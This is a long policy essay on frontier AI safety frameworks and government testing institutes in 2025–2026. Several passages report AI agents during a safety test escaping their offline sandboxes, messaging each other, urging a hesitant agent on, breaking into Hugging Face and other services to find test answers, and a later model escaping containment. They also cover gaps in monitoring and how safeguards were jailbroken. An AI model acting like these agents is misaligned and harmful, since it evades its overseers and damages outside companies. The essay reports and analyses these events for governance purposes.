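Neither company held back a model in 2025. At these levels the rules required safeguards before release, and a company that started early enough could have them ready without losing time. This is how an if-then commitment should work, and the safeguards were real, but these releases could not show whether a company would stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

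OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, High for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. In February 2026, safety experts accused the company of skipping the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also operate on their own for long periods, which this one had not been shown to do.

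The framework's text is closer to the critics' reading. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the measures for High cyber models, with no further condition. It mentioned long-range autonomy in the next column, which explained why such models were dangerous. OpenAI could fairly say that this explanation showed the rule's purpose. Still, it had chosen the reading that did not require it to have the safeguards, and their absence mattered five months later.

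### An attack during a safety test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, and set them up to run separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest public model, also took part. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services.

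The agents were cheating on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most agents already had the answers but wrongly concluded that the grading software would also check how they had found them, so the break-in did not improve their scores. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

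Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, more than a week after the agents had first obtained credentials for Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July. They isolated the research model's weights, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had deactivated the model.

This incident was a small, recoverable version of what the 2023 warnings described. Models that their developers did not fully understand had got past the controls on them, and the developers were among the last to know. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

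### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on models its staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, and nobody was monitoring the research model while it took a test. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

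OpenAI's reasoning was circular because it decided how closely to watch the model from an estimate of the same abilities the test was meant to measure. The framework made the problem worse because it calls for testing a version of a model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools. A hacker who steals or tricks the model might get the same performance from it, and staff learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack, so this way of testing is sensible. But it can make a model most dangerous during a test, and the framework attached most of its safeguards to release or to large-scale use inside the company.

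An internal team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that an agent was leaving messages and had reached the internet without permission. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, staff fixed the faults they knew about and resumed the tests. OpenAI says the significance of the May observations was not apparent to the leaders who handled the outage, and that it is still reviewing how this happened.

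The New York Times gave a harsher account on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises it as reporting that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began to hack outside systems. The two accounts may concern different warnings. In OpenAI's account, the information never reached the right people, and a better reporting procedure might have helped, whereas the newspaper reported that they received it and disregarded it. The framework lets any employee report a suspected breach, but it does not oblige executives to act on a concern that falls short of one.

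### What OpenAI had promised at "Critical"

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

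Four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Nolan quoted several experts who thought its models had already reached that threshold. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have the required safeguards before it continued. OpenAI did not answer and said it was carrying out a thorough review. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading. He also thought this could be disputed, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited covered "all severity levels".

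That doubt affects only the first definition. Under the second, the models had combined several new flaws to break into a real company, and no one had even given them the goal of attacking it. OpenAI might reply that Hugging Face was not a "hardened" target, a term the framework does not define. It might also point out that the threshold describes one model, while in July many agents pooled their discoveries and achieved more than any could have alone. That reply would expose a gap in the rule, since companies now routinely run agents in groups. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI never rated the research model Critical.

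OpenAI gave that rating to a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the July attack. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its tests could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

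On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This trigger is more impersonal than anything in the framework itself, because staff are expected to stop when they are uncertain, without a decision by the chief executive.

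OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though it says the figure varies considerably by task. This is still a large recurring expense for a safeguard that produces nothing OpenAI can sell.

OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the test material in training, staff built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turn them into working attacks.

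In the same document OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of the July test with bait placed outside the permitted area, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56 per cent of trials and Astra in none. But Astra still failed to refuse about one disguised request in twelve, which is why OpenAI added other layers of protection. A model that recognises a simulation may also behave better there than elsewhere.

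OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to limit the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to people who defend computer systems. False alarms could also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Did OpenAI halt?

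OpenAI ended its main pause on 28 August, when it restarted its largest training run. Four days later, it designated Astra as having reached the level at which development had to halt. The company can argue that it had already done what the clause required, because it had held back the run, written stricter requirements and resumed only once these were in place. The clause also only requires OpenAI to *specify* suitable standards before it resumes, although other passages in the framework call for safeguards that work during development.

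On a plain reading, though, a halt to development means a halt to all of it. Smaller training runs and tests of Astra continued throughout August, and the framework makes no exception for them. OpenAI itself speaks only of slowing the pace and delaying parts of the work. It did not publish a Critical standard that outsiders could compare with its safeguards. It described many of the measures, but outsiders cannot tell whether they are the standard or just what was ready by the end of August. OpenAI also did not update the framework before a model reached the threshold.

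Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra each received their rating and their clearance for release together. The public never saw a company declare that a model had crossed a threshold and then wait for safeguards with the outcome still uncertain. Astra came closest, because OpenAI, to its credit, gave a warning 25 days before the designation. But a company that controls the date of the official finding can time it so that it doesn't coincide with a halt.

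### A wider halt for a smaller incident

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be looking up information got round the limits on its training environment and contacted a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, whereas in a July incident this had taken more than a week. OpenAI judged the new incident less serious than the July one, but it stopped the training and testing of its latest models and their use with tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal.

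The rapid alarm suggests that the August monitoring was worthwhile. Other safeguards were less effective. The training process already penalised this kind of escape, but the model escaped anyway. OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with more work on alignment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports in its headline that the company's "kill switch failed".

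Accounts differ on whether OpenAI halted training before or after it came under public pressure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt to 25 September, a few hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. If OpenAI's dates are right, it stopped work five days before the bad publicity, which makes the halt harder to explain as a public relations measure. OpenAI had said that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Confidence is a looser condition than the one in the framework, and only OpenAI could judge when it had been met.

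The November account gives more concrete conditions. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI divides its safeguards into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. Models now train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output must stop within 35 seconds. Engineers can time this in a drill, which would reveal a failure of the kind TechSpot reported.

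### Rule or judgement

OpenAI stopped or restricted work four times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The threshold had a clear part in two of them.

| Stop | What stopped | What set it off | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The attack | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Tests that could not rule out Critical ability | Moving each task to a more secure environment |
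| Until 28 August | The largest reinforcement learning run | The attack and the Astra tests | New requirements for that run |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | A research model's limited access to the internet | OpenAI's confidence in its added safeguards |

The broadest stop had the least basis in the written rules. OpenAI's framework did not require it to halt all its most advanced training after a minor escape. Executives decided to do so because something had gone wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training over such fears, the second leading developer to do so. According to 北京商报, the company had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had escaped test environments and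 reached real outside systems. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. A cyberattack threshold cannot have caused the pause, because Anthropic's policy does not have one.

OpenAI's published definition of Critical did let Calvin and Johnson ask in July whether the company had met that threshold, and two weeks later OpenAI used the same definition to explain to the public what it had found in Astra. Without the definition, staff might have treated the model's hacking scores as good news about a new product. This is a guess, but OpenAI did act within a day of finding that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, which is quick for a large company with a valuable model.

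The Astra case does not show whether OpenAI acted out of conviction or self-protection. The company gave up weeks of work on its best model and accepted a lasting drain on its computing power. But it had just hacked another company, and a second attack by a stronger model could have brought lawsuits and new laws. A cautious board with no interest in the 2023 warnings might have made the same decisions. A better test would be a company that stops at a threshold before anything has gone wrong.

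### A rewrite still to come

In August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. No new version seems to have appeared by the start of December. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices on 28 September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November, and the account of 18 November describes how the company manages risk but does not replace the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is a separate legal compliance document in which OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

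The September guidelines suggest where the rewrite may be heading. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue *any* reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. This approach would require a company to make a case for safety before continuing, whereas the 2025 framework let it continue until a test showed danger. The new requirement would have covered the research model that caused damage in July before anyone had rated it.

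A company that rewrites a rule the first time it applies may have learned that the rule was wrong, or may want to escape it. One sign is whether the new version is stricter. Anthropic's edit of May 2025 weakened a security requirement days before the company had to meet it. OpenAI's changes of 2026 look so far like learning, for two reasons. They have added requirements: wider monitoring, offline training, a time limit for stopping a job and a review before each new stage of a model's use. The old framework also had a real fault, because it dealt mainly with what people might do with a released model, and the July attack came from a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

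OpenAI's framework does not yet include the company's strictest practices, which OpenAI has described in a series of announcements. Its leaders can drop these practices more easily than a published rule, and outsiders would find it harder to notice. In Weber's terms, this is closer to patrimonial than to legal-rational authority, because much depends on what the leaders continue to want. They can also amend the framework, but it has a changelog, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes.

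If OpenAI rewrites its framework, the promise to halt is the wording most at risk. That promise covers biology and AI self-improvement as well as hacking. Keeping it and adding safety cases would make the rule stricter. If OpenAI instead replaced the promise with a safety case, it could keep training a Critical model whenever its own leaders accepted the argument that this was safe.

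## Government institutes and the testing of models

In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published the first safety framework, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that governments had to test AI models too, rather than rely on the companies' own tests. Within a week, Britain and the United States had each announced an institute to test models. Both governments have since removed the word "safety" from their institute's name. When the American government began to control the release of models in 2026, it largely bypassed its own testers.

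### From a warning to an office in London

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He used "God-like AI" to mean a machine that learns and acts without supervision and might make people obsolete or destroy them. He suggested that governments allow attempts to build one only in a single isolated facility, and let nothing out until its builders had proved it safe. In June the British government made him chair of a new £100 million taskforce, which it soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce.

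In a clear case of what Weber called routinization, a man who had become known for a warning received a post, a staff and a budget. But the post gave him no power to slow anyone down. His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, whose research centre had produced ARC Evals. From the start, it also included people who had never belonged to the movement, such as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

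In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. Its mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its staff were to test models for abilities that could help attackers, weak safeguards, loss of control, and harm to society, including biased outputs. The government said the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe.

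Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. His department said the new name reflected the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also promised that the institute's work would not change. Hogarth said it had focused on security "from the start".

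Hogarth's advisory board supports his account, but the founding document only partly supports it, because it committed the institute to testing for bias. Kyle's announcement didn't include loss of control among its examples, but the institute's staff kept working on it. In April 2025 they published a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. That summer the institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research. In December it reported that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tasks, in simplified conditions, had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

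### Three names in Washington

The Commerce Department put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, so it also employed someone from the circle that had given the warnings. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a programme to reduce the risks of models and mark synthetic content so that people could tell it from real content.

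In May 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported on a draft press release that kept "safety" in the institute's name and left its duties largely unchanged. In June, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov/FCW, he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

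The table compares what each government announced at the founding of its institute and at the first change of name.

| Institute | Risks | Purpose | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Help for attackers; weak safeguards; loss of control; social harms, including bias | To minimise surprise to the UK and humanity | Tests by agreement with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; fraud and child sexual abuse | To protect citizens and allies from people who would use AI against them | Unchanged |
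| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | To develop standards for safe and trustworthy AI | Tests by agreement with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; foreign AI systems | To "evaluate and enhance" American innovation and keep it secure | Unchanged |

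The institutes' powers barely changed, because neither government had given its institute any. Their purpose changed much more in America than in Britain. Commerce had founded the American office to find dangers in American models. Nextgov/FCW reported that CAISI also had to represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which meant defending the ​companies that made those models.

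By November 2026 the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Nick Bostrom had used the same word in 2014 for the kind of machine that might destroy humanity, but the American government now uses it for the industry it wants to promote.

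The center was struggling by then. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had lost one director within days of hiring him in April and his successor a few months later. The head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press reported that the successor had resigned, but Representative Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted both men. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute findings the industry disliked, while others thought closer ties to the president might bring the center more money.

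Weber would not have considered this a functioning bureaucracy. The office outlasted the person who held it, as he thought an office should, but it lacked the fixed lines of supervision and secure careers he also expected. An official who can lose a post within days, and whose second superior is not on any published chart, has good reason to consider what the White House wants to hear.

### What NIST took out of its own sentences

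A change of name can be cosmetic, so the consortium that NIST attached to the institute is a better place to check whether anything else changed. NIST reused its old text for the consortium in 2026, and a reader can see which words it removed.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the founding notice in the government's official gazette, invited companies, universities and non-profits to help build a science of AI measurement. More than 280 organisations eventually took part. In May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in a second notice and revised the scope of its research. In both notices, NIST promises "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". Their purpose in 2023 was "to promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", but in 2026 NIST dropped the words "responsible", "safe"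 and "trustworthy", and the purpose became "to promote the development and use of AI".

In 2023, NIST gave four reasons for having a consortium: to manage the broad risks of AI, to help protect "the public and our planet", to reduce uncertainty in the market, and to encourage innovation. When NIST renamed the consortium, its press release quoted its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, who repeated the 2023 sentence nearly word for word but kept only the reason about innovation. NIST described the change as an expansion of the consortium's scope.

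The work changed less than the language used to describe it. One of the six new task groups is building tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and another is drafting standards for testing whether a system meets its requirements. NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security. The word "bias" still appears in the title of a group that will work with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. That group's stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use these models with confidence, whereas in 2023 NIST treated bias as a question of fairness to the public.

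Kalberg's distinction between formal and substantive rationality applies to the removal of "safe" in the 2026 wording. The change does not make anyone run fewer tests, and staff can measure a model by exactly the same procedure under either wording, but their response to a bad result depends on the purpose of the test. A model that was useful but unsafe counted as a failure under the 2023 wording, whereas the 2026 wording leaves open whether it does.

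### One model, tested before release

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all the leading developers.

The institutes nevertheless published their first joint test in full. In the autumn of 2024, Anthropic gave both of them an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held. The hacking tests were puzzles in which the model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. For AI development, the American staff asked the model to improve small machine learning systems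 and scored it from 0 (no improvement) to 100 (the best that people had achieved).

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Best comparison model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5 | 35 |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36 | 29 |
| Improving machine learning systems (US) | 57 | 48 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66 | 64 |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47 | 35 |

On these tests, the model performed roughly as well as its rivals in hacking and a little better in AI development. The public hacking set had 40 puzzles, so each puzzle accounted for 2.5 percentage points. In most cases, the testers used publicly known methods to get around the model's safeguards and obtain answers it should have refused to give. They noted that this was also true of other companies' models.

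The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, but did not publish them until 19 November, four weeks after the release. The institutes had set no pass mark, so the model did not fail despite its weak safeguards. They compared it with other models and left the decision about release to Anthropic.

An institute can do roughly three things about a bad result: tell the developer, warn ministers and other agencies, and publish it. It cannot order a company to delay a release or repair a safeguard, whereas the European Union's AI Office can fine developers. The Associated Press draws a comparison with American road safety officials, who crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards that manufacturers must meet.

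Reporting a flaw to the developer can be enough to get it fixed when the developer wants to know about it. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and combined them into an attack that could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Such fixes benefit the company because customers want their accounts to be secure. Nobody has published a case in which an institute told a company to hold back a profitable model and the company complied.

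### The network that stopped mentioning safety

Publishing their methods was less risky for the institutes than publishing their results, and they set up a network to compare methods. Delegates from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. By then, staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested Meta's Llama 3.1 together and learned that small differences in procedure could change a score. If one country's testers allow a model more attempts than another's do, the two teams may disagree about whether it is dangerous even though it behaves the same way for both.

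In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The ten members stayed the same, but the new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", and it describes an activity without giving a reason for it. That made it easy for the American government to remain a member. Laboratories that agree on how to measure something can be very useful even if their governments disagree about why it matters.

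The network has no models of its own to test, and American companies own most of the important ones. This became a problem in 2026, when the US government started to decide who could see them first.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported soon after that the White House, which had promised to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, suggested vetting them before release "just like an FDA drug", according to a commentary in Just Security.

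Trump was due to sign an executive order in May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, the most prominent objection was that reviewing models would slow American companies in their race with China, while the more significant legal concern was that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's time with each model from the draft's 90 days to 30.

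Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

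The order gave CAISI no part in this. Officials had to consult NIST when they designed the benchmark and the framework, but the director of the NSA could designate a model without consulting NIST. The order was also narrower than the safety institute's work, which had included biology, AI development and safeguards as well as hacking. A model's ability in biology does not affect whether the order covers it.

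President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, required developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This was a crude measure, since a model trained with less computing power can still be dangerous. But the threshold was public, so a company could work out before training whether it would have to report, whereas under Trump's order it has to ask the government.

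### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on export controls, the rules that keep sensitive goods and know-how from reaching other countries. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported that the government cited national security. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it had no good way to tell which users were foreign nationals. The models returned on 1 July.

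The government appears to have acted because someone had found a way round the models' safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the discovery to a report from Amazon and criticises the decision because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Neither could have applied, because officials had until 1 August to develop the benchmark. Testers had also got round the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and no one had withdrawn it. The danger was greater in 2026, since a model that refuses nothing can do more harm if it is also expert at hacking. But Anthropic and its competitors had no published standard for how hard a safeguard had to be to get round.

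Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had dropped its plan for an open launch at the government's request. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad release. That month CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government had begun to decide which companies could see new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves.

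Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July but did not publish it. People who had heard it discussed told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it excludes open models, which anyone can download. It would therefore not apply to an open model that could hack as well as Mythos, even though nobody could recall that model once people had copied it.

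### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner calls these arrangements a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for Lawfare. He set out the case at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. A licensing authority decides what standards a product must meet, who may have it early and when the public can buy it. Conner argues that the administration now does all three for the most advanced models. No single step amounts to a licence, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models worked as a threat, and OpenAI limited its own launch two weeks later. On this view, complying with a request from a government that has just shut down a competitor's product isn't really voluntary.

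Conner works for a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay for the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. Its author had called the order an involuntary approval regime when Trump signed it, and saw the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

In reply, Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Another article in Just Security supports them on the law, arguing that the administration could not lawfully require licensing without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate. It wanted good relations with a large customer, and a cautious launch of a model that could hack was defensible on its merits.

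But the disclaimer covers only one section of one order. The Commerce Department did not need that section in June, because export controls rest on other laws. A developer can therefore decline the voluntary review without breaking any rule, release its model, and lose it three days later under a different power. So Conner is more convincing on how the system works in practice, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. There is less evidence about other developers.

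"Licensing" is in one respect too favourable a term, because an applicant for a pilot's licence can read the requirements, learn why he failed and appeal. *Transformer* calls the June action the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Conner does not object to the government stopping a dangerous model, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts.

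By June 2026, companies had spent three years writing rules that no outsider could enforce. That month the American government enforced a decision without having published a rule for it, which in Weber's terms is patrimonial rule. The NSA may well apply its benchmark strictly, but the president's staff would still decide matters the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Official secrets

Weber thought that officials gain power from their expertise and add to it by keeping what they know secret. He said that bureaucracy invented the official secret, and that officials defend it far beyond fields such as diplomacy and war, where it serves a purpose. A badly informed parliament suits them because it cannot contradict them. He proposed giving parliament the right to question officials and see their files.

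American officials began to restrict information about model tests in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports while it carried out the new order. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House about the pause in a letter and argued that publishing CAISI's research helps American developers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August Khanna, a Democrat, asked why CAISI had also removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. CAISI was still not publishing in November.

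Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked the government for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, and sued on 1 September to get them, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government agreed that month to a process for producing key documents and then declined to produce them. On 30 October the government sent an index of 30 records but withheld all 60 pages of the records themselves.

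According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index includes the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages, nearly all of them emails, that tell AI companies which partners may have early access to a model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, so officials were already choosing who could use new models five weeks before they finished the framework for making that choice.

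Some of this secrecy has a purpose. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models on the answers, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the agency considers most useful. The partner lists may reveal which companies run sensitive systems, and the government says it drew them from confidential customer lists. These reasons don't apply to the remaining record, a draft of the executive order that the government identified as the record about its legal authority. The government withheld the draft as privileged advice, without invoking national security, and a legal opinion wouldn't help anyone attack a power station. Weber's suspicion that officials keep secrets for their own convenience seems fair in this case.

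From an official's standpoint, the arrangement does surprisingly well on the five tests drawn from Weber. It has a written framework, a threshold, a responsible office, files, and a government that can enforce its decisions against companies. A later administration or a judge could reconstruct much of what happened. But the public cannot read the framework or learn the threshold, so neither voters nor most companies can tell whether the government is following its own rules. According to Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected on X to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

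Weber claimed that bureaucrats know more than anyone they deal with, except capitalists, who know their own businesses better. AI companies still have this advantage over officials. The NSA can measure how well a finished model hacks, but it depends on the developer to hand the model over and explain how it was trained. CAISI also knows less than the companies, and it has lost one of the few ways an underfunded institute could get help, which was to publish its methods so that outside researchers could find mistakes in them.

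Under the order, the American government can see a covered model before any other trusted partner. Conner's Lawfare article lists as an unanswered question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's institute would get access to the models after its American counterpart, despite having more money and staff.

### Lost, or renamed?

When governments renamed the institutes, they may have dropped the original concern and kept only the offices. It is also plausible that they kept the concern and chose names that ministers of any party could defend in a budget meeting.

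History supports the second account. In November 2024, while the American body was still a safety institute, it set up a taskforce with the Defense Department, the NSA and ten national laboratories to test models for dangers in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security and in conventional military use. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* adds that more than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. Security was thus a large part of the body's work before it was renamed, and that work continued afterward. In the summer of 2026, the government also gained more influence over releases than the safety institute ever had. People who wanted the state to be able to withhold a dangerous model got much of what they asked for, though not in the form they would have chosen.

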